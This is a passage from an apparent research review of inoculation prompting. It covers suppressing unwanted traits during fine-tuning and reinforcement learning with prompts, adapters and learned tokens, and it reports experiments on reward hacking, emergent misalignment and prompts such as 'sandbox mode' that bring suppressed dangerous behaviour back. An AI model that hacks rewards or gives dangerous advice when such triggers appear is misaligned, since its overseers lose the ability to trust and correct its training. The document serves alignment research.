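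In this example, paraphrasing removes the conditionalization and leaves the effect of the request. If real models worked the same way, the suppression that survived paraphrasing would measure how much meaning contributed, and the lack of any surviving suppression with insecure code would show that meaning contributed little or nothing. But real models are more complicated. The example can't explain why irrelevant prompts made Spanish and capitals carry over better, and Riché and Warncke point out that paraphrasing may also slow down the learning that real inoculation depends on. A better test of meaning would use one fixed paraphrase per run and compare the finished models.

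Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts and Tan and colleagues' placebo gave conflicting results for insecure code. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and trained each condition only once, so chance may explain some of the difference between individual prompts. They also found that results depended on details such as which neutral prompt they used in the test. They think inoculation that works well mainly involves a genuine effect on the trait the prompt describes, with conditionalization also contributing, but they couldn't determine how much each contributed.

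If the prompt asks for exactly what the examples show, such as insecure code, the model may already match them so well that it learns almost nothing from the training. An observer might then conclude that the prompt selectively blocked a bad trait when it had blocked learning in general.

### The same examples with the prompts rearranged

If conditionalization is occurring, the effect of training should depend on which examples have the prompt as well as on what the prompt means. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in six combinations of models and traits. The responses showed only the wanted trait in 5% of their fine-tuning examples, and both the wanted and the unwanted trait in the other 95%.

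Three training setups used the same examples with different prompts. In the first, every example had the inoculation prompt. In the second, the clean 5% had an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt, and in the third, those examples had a variety of prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Switching the clean examples to the ordinary prompt preserved more of the wanted trait on average and reduced the unwanted one. Using varied prompts reduced the unwanted trait further on average. For poetic style, however, the single ordinary prompt gave worse results than using the inoculation prompt on every example.

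These conditions differed in how well the inoculation prompt predicted the unwanted trait, while the responses and the prompt's meaning stayed the same. When every example has the prompt, the data contain no evidence about behaviour without it. When the clean examples have other prompts, the model can learn to show the unwanted trait only when the prompt requests it, and to show the wanted trait everywhere.

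Mistakenly putting the inoculation prompt on clean examples made little difference, but leaving it off examples with the unwanted trait substantially increased how often the trait appeared later. When a trainer isn't sure whether an example has the trait, including the prompt is therefore safer.

### Inoculation without words

If a prompt works by making the model show the unwanted trait during training, then anything else that does so should work too. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. They trained one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait and froze it. With that adapter attached, they trained a second one on examples of both the unwanted trait and a wanted one, then removed the first.

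Training with the adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait across nine set-ups, though it also weakened the wanted one somewhat. It also worked where prompts failed. In one case, the examples were French text scrambled with a cipher, and the aim was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. A prompt was little help because the model couldn't use the cipher on request. With the adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher.

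Two controls tested whether any added weights would have the same effect. With a random adapter of the same size, the results were about the same as with no inoculation. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait, though much less than the right adapter did, and also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues suggest that this smaller effect may be conditionalization on the adapter's presence. Their results therefore resemble those for prompts, in that a fixed feature of training has a general effect and the right content has a larger, selective one.

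A supporter of the first view can argue from these experiments that descriptions have no special role. On this account, "You always speak in Spanish" is one way to make a model speak Spanish, and an adapter is another. By Yablo's standard, the proportional cause of the suppression would be that the model already showed the trait during training, which is true in both cases. The prompt's meaning would still explain why it had that effect when a fact about Venus did not.

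This account fits midtraining less easily. The documents about affordability came before the cheese transcripts, and nothing was removed afterwards. The documents strengthened a value in new situations, whereas inoculation weakens a trait outside the training context.

### Labels with a meaning learned from documents

A new token, a unit of text that the model has never seen, starts with no associations. Researchers can give it a meaning and then check whether that meaning affects later training.

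O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a token that named a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behaved badly in this mode but well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

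The model with the documents and the prompts gave dangerous advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for another model with the same prompts but no documents. The two also differed in how their software split up the token's name, but the main difference was whether the model had learned what the label meant. The prompts alone did not reduce misalignment.

The documents' topic mattered less than one might expect. O'Brien and colleagues wrote other sets in which the AI related everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaved no differently in quarantine mode. The table gives the average drop in misalignment, in percentage points, compared with a model that had no documents.

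| Topic of the documents | Dangerous advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| Harmless behaviour | 9.3 | 13.3 |

Documents about harmless behaviour had less than a third of the effect of the other kind on dangerous advice, and about two thirds of the effect on broader misalignment. The documents' meaning evidently contributed, but a model also benefited from merely learning to treat the token as marking a special situation. In a larger, 550-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of document worked about equally well, and in a smaller model the method wasn't consistently effective.

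Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, compared tokens with and without a learned meaning more directly. They trained one token on pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, so that the model could use the token to name the trait. The other began as a copy of the word "thing" and had no such training. When they used the tokens as inoculation prompts for dangerous sports and financial advice, the danger in the model's later answers averaged 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trained token and 0.152 with the copy. Results from repeated runs overlapped in three of six comparisons.

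A label with almost no relevant meaning did nearly as well here, whereas the quarantine label without documents had no effect. The difference may lie in the examples. Half of Africa and Holmes's training data were clean answers without the label, so the model could learn from the data alone that the label went with danger. O'Brien and colleagues' advice examples had no such contrast, so the model had to know the label's meaning already.

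Africa and Holmes found another use for the trained meaning. After training with the copied token, typing "thing" brought the dangerous behaviour back in two of three models. Ordinary prompts about sports and finance hardly ever brought it back after training with the token that had the trained meaning. The behaviour was still there, though, since it returned when they restored the deleted token.

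### Prompts that deny the trait and still bring it out

The prompts that bring back a suppressed trait are further evidence about what the model learned. If it had learned to behave badly when asked, a prompt asking for good behaviour should keep it well behaved.

The learner's reading of a description often doesn't change what the same training teaches. Riché and colleagues inoculated models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and then told them that they were not malicious or evil, which brought misalignment back. A harmless sentence with the same structure ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant") had the same effect, as did a remark that good and evil are hard to define. Removing an inoculation adapter left far fewer of these accidental triggers.

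The quarantine models had a similar weakness. Telling the fine-tuned model it was in "sandbox mode" raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 38%, and "quarantine mode" raised it to 51%, although neither prompt contained the special token. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the same prompts produced no dangerous advice. In models that O'Brien and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, telling the model it was not in quarantine mode often still triggered bad behaviour, though this varied widely between runs.

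These models often ignored negation, which is an important part of a sentence's meaning. That fits conditionalization on words and sentence patterns better than an understanding of the request. But "sandbox" and "quarantine" are spelled very differently, so the model can't have been responding to spelling alone.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better explanation in the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity just before the model began to answer, under many different prompts, and measured how closely it resembled the activity during inoculated training. For misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly each prompt brought the trait back, compared with 0.67 for a standard measure of text similarity. For capital letters,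 the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24.

The effect of a prompt may therefore depend on how the trained model represents it, which can differ from what the prompt means to a person. For example, the model's representation of a description could leave out the word "not", and the description could then affect training through the remaining content. The study covered only two behaviours in one family of models, and it didn't alter the models' internal activity to test whether their behaviour would change as a result.

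### When the model earns a reward

The strongest results so far come from models trained to copy supplied responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so a description can also change which responses the reward function scores.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their quarantine experiment with a reward for dangerous advice. They used a language-model judge to rate how dangerous each answer was, then trained the model on those scores with GRPO. Without inoculation, misalignment rose almost to its maximum, both on new questions about risky activities and on unrelated tests.

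Models that first read documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour in quarantine mode learned to give dangerous advice in that mode. Their rate of dangerous advice outside it stayed close to the lowest possible in every run. Documents about baking, the Golden Gate Bridge or unchanged behaviour did not contain the misalignment. All the models trained on the same questions with the same scoring rule, so the difference must have come from the documents. This is better evidence that the documents' meaning matters than the supervised version, where the harmless documents had also helped.

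The documents described how AI systems behave in a certain mode, and the reward happened to favour that behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the models understood what they were being rewarded for. Narrower sets of documents, including one only about dangerous advice, slowed the spread of misalignment but didn't prevent it. Learning also began at very different times across runs, which makes comparisons at a fixed stopping point less reliable.

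A second version of the experiment rewarded both dangerous advice and obedience to formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks. The models learned to follow the instructions inside and outside quarantine mode, as the researchers wanted. But adding such instructions to a test question made misaligned answers more likely, even without the special token. The models had partly associated the bad behaviour with the formatting instructions, which no document had described as dangerous. Ordinary inoculation prompts largely avoided this problem.

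The best-known test in reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's production training could also become misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable, a method called inoculation, weakened the link between hacking and this broader misalignment. According to Riché and colleagues, inoculation reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. The prompt was meant to change what else the model learned from being rewarded for hacking, so it could be useful without stopping the hacking.

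This experiment comes closer than the cheese experiment to describing a reward, because its prompt concerns behaviour that the reward function rewards. One interpretation is that a model rewarded for forbidden behaviour learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while a model rewarded for permitted behaviour does not. Another is conditionalization, in which the broader misalignment becomes tied to the prompt and reappears when something resembles it. A drop in misalignment without the prompt isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. An irrelevant fixed prompt, a set of paraphrases and a prompt forbidding the hack would each help to do so.

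Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite work by Wong and co-workers in which inoculation only partially protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's use of the method shows that the company found it worthwhile, but isn't a controlled test of why it works.

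Permission to hack can also make a model try hacking more often, so training reinforces more hacks. Two runs with the same reward function may therefore produce different rewards. To isolate the effect of the words on the update, an experimenter has to let the model write its responses under one prompt and then train on those responses under another.

Azarbal and co-workers do something close to this in a method they call recontextualization. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on them as if the prompt had permitted it. Tan and colleagues report that this can reduce specification gaming. The method reverses the earlier experiment in which correct labels still taught hacking. There, the model wrote its answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating, and was trained on them with that encouragement removed. In both cases, the prompt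 used in training differs from the one that produced the response.
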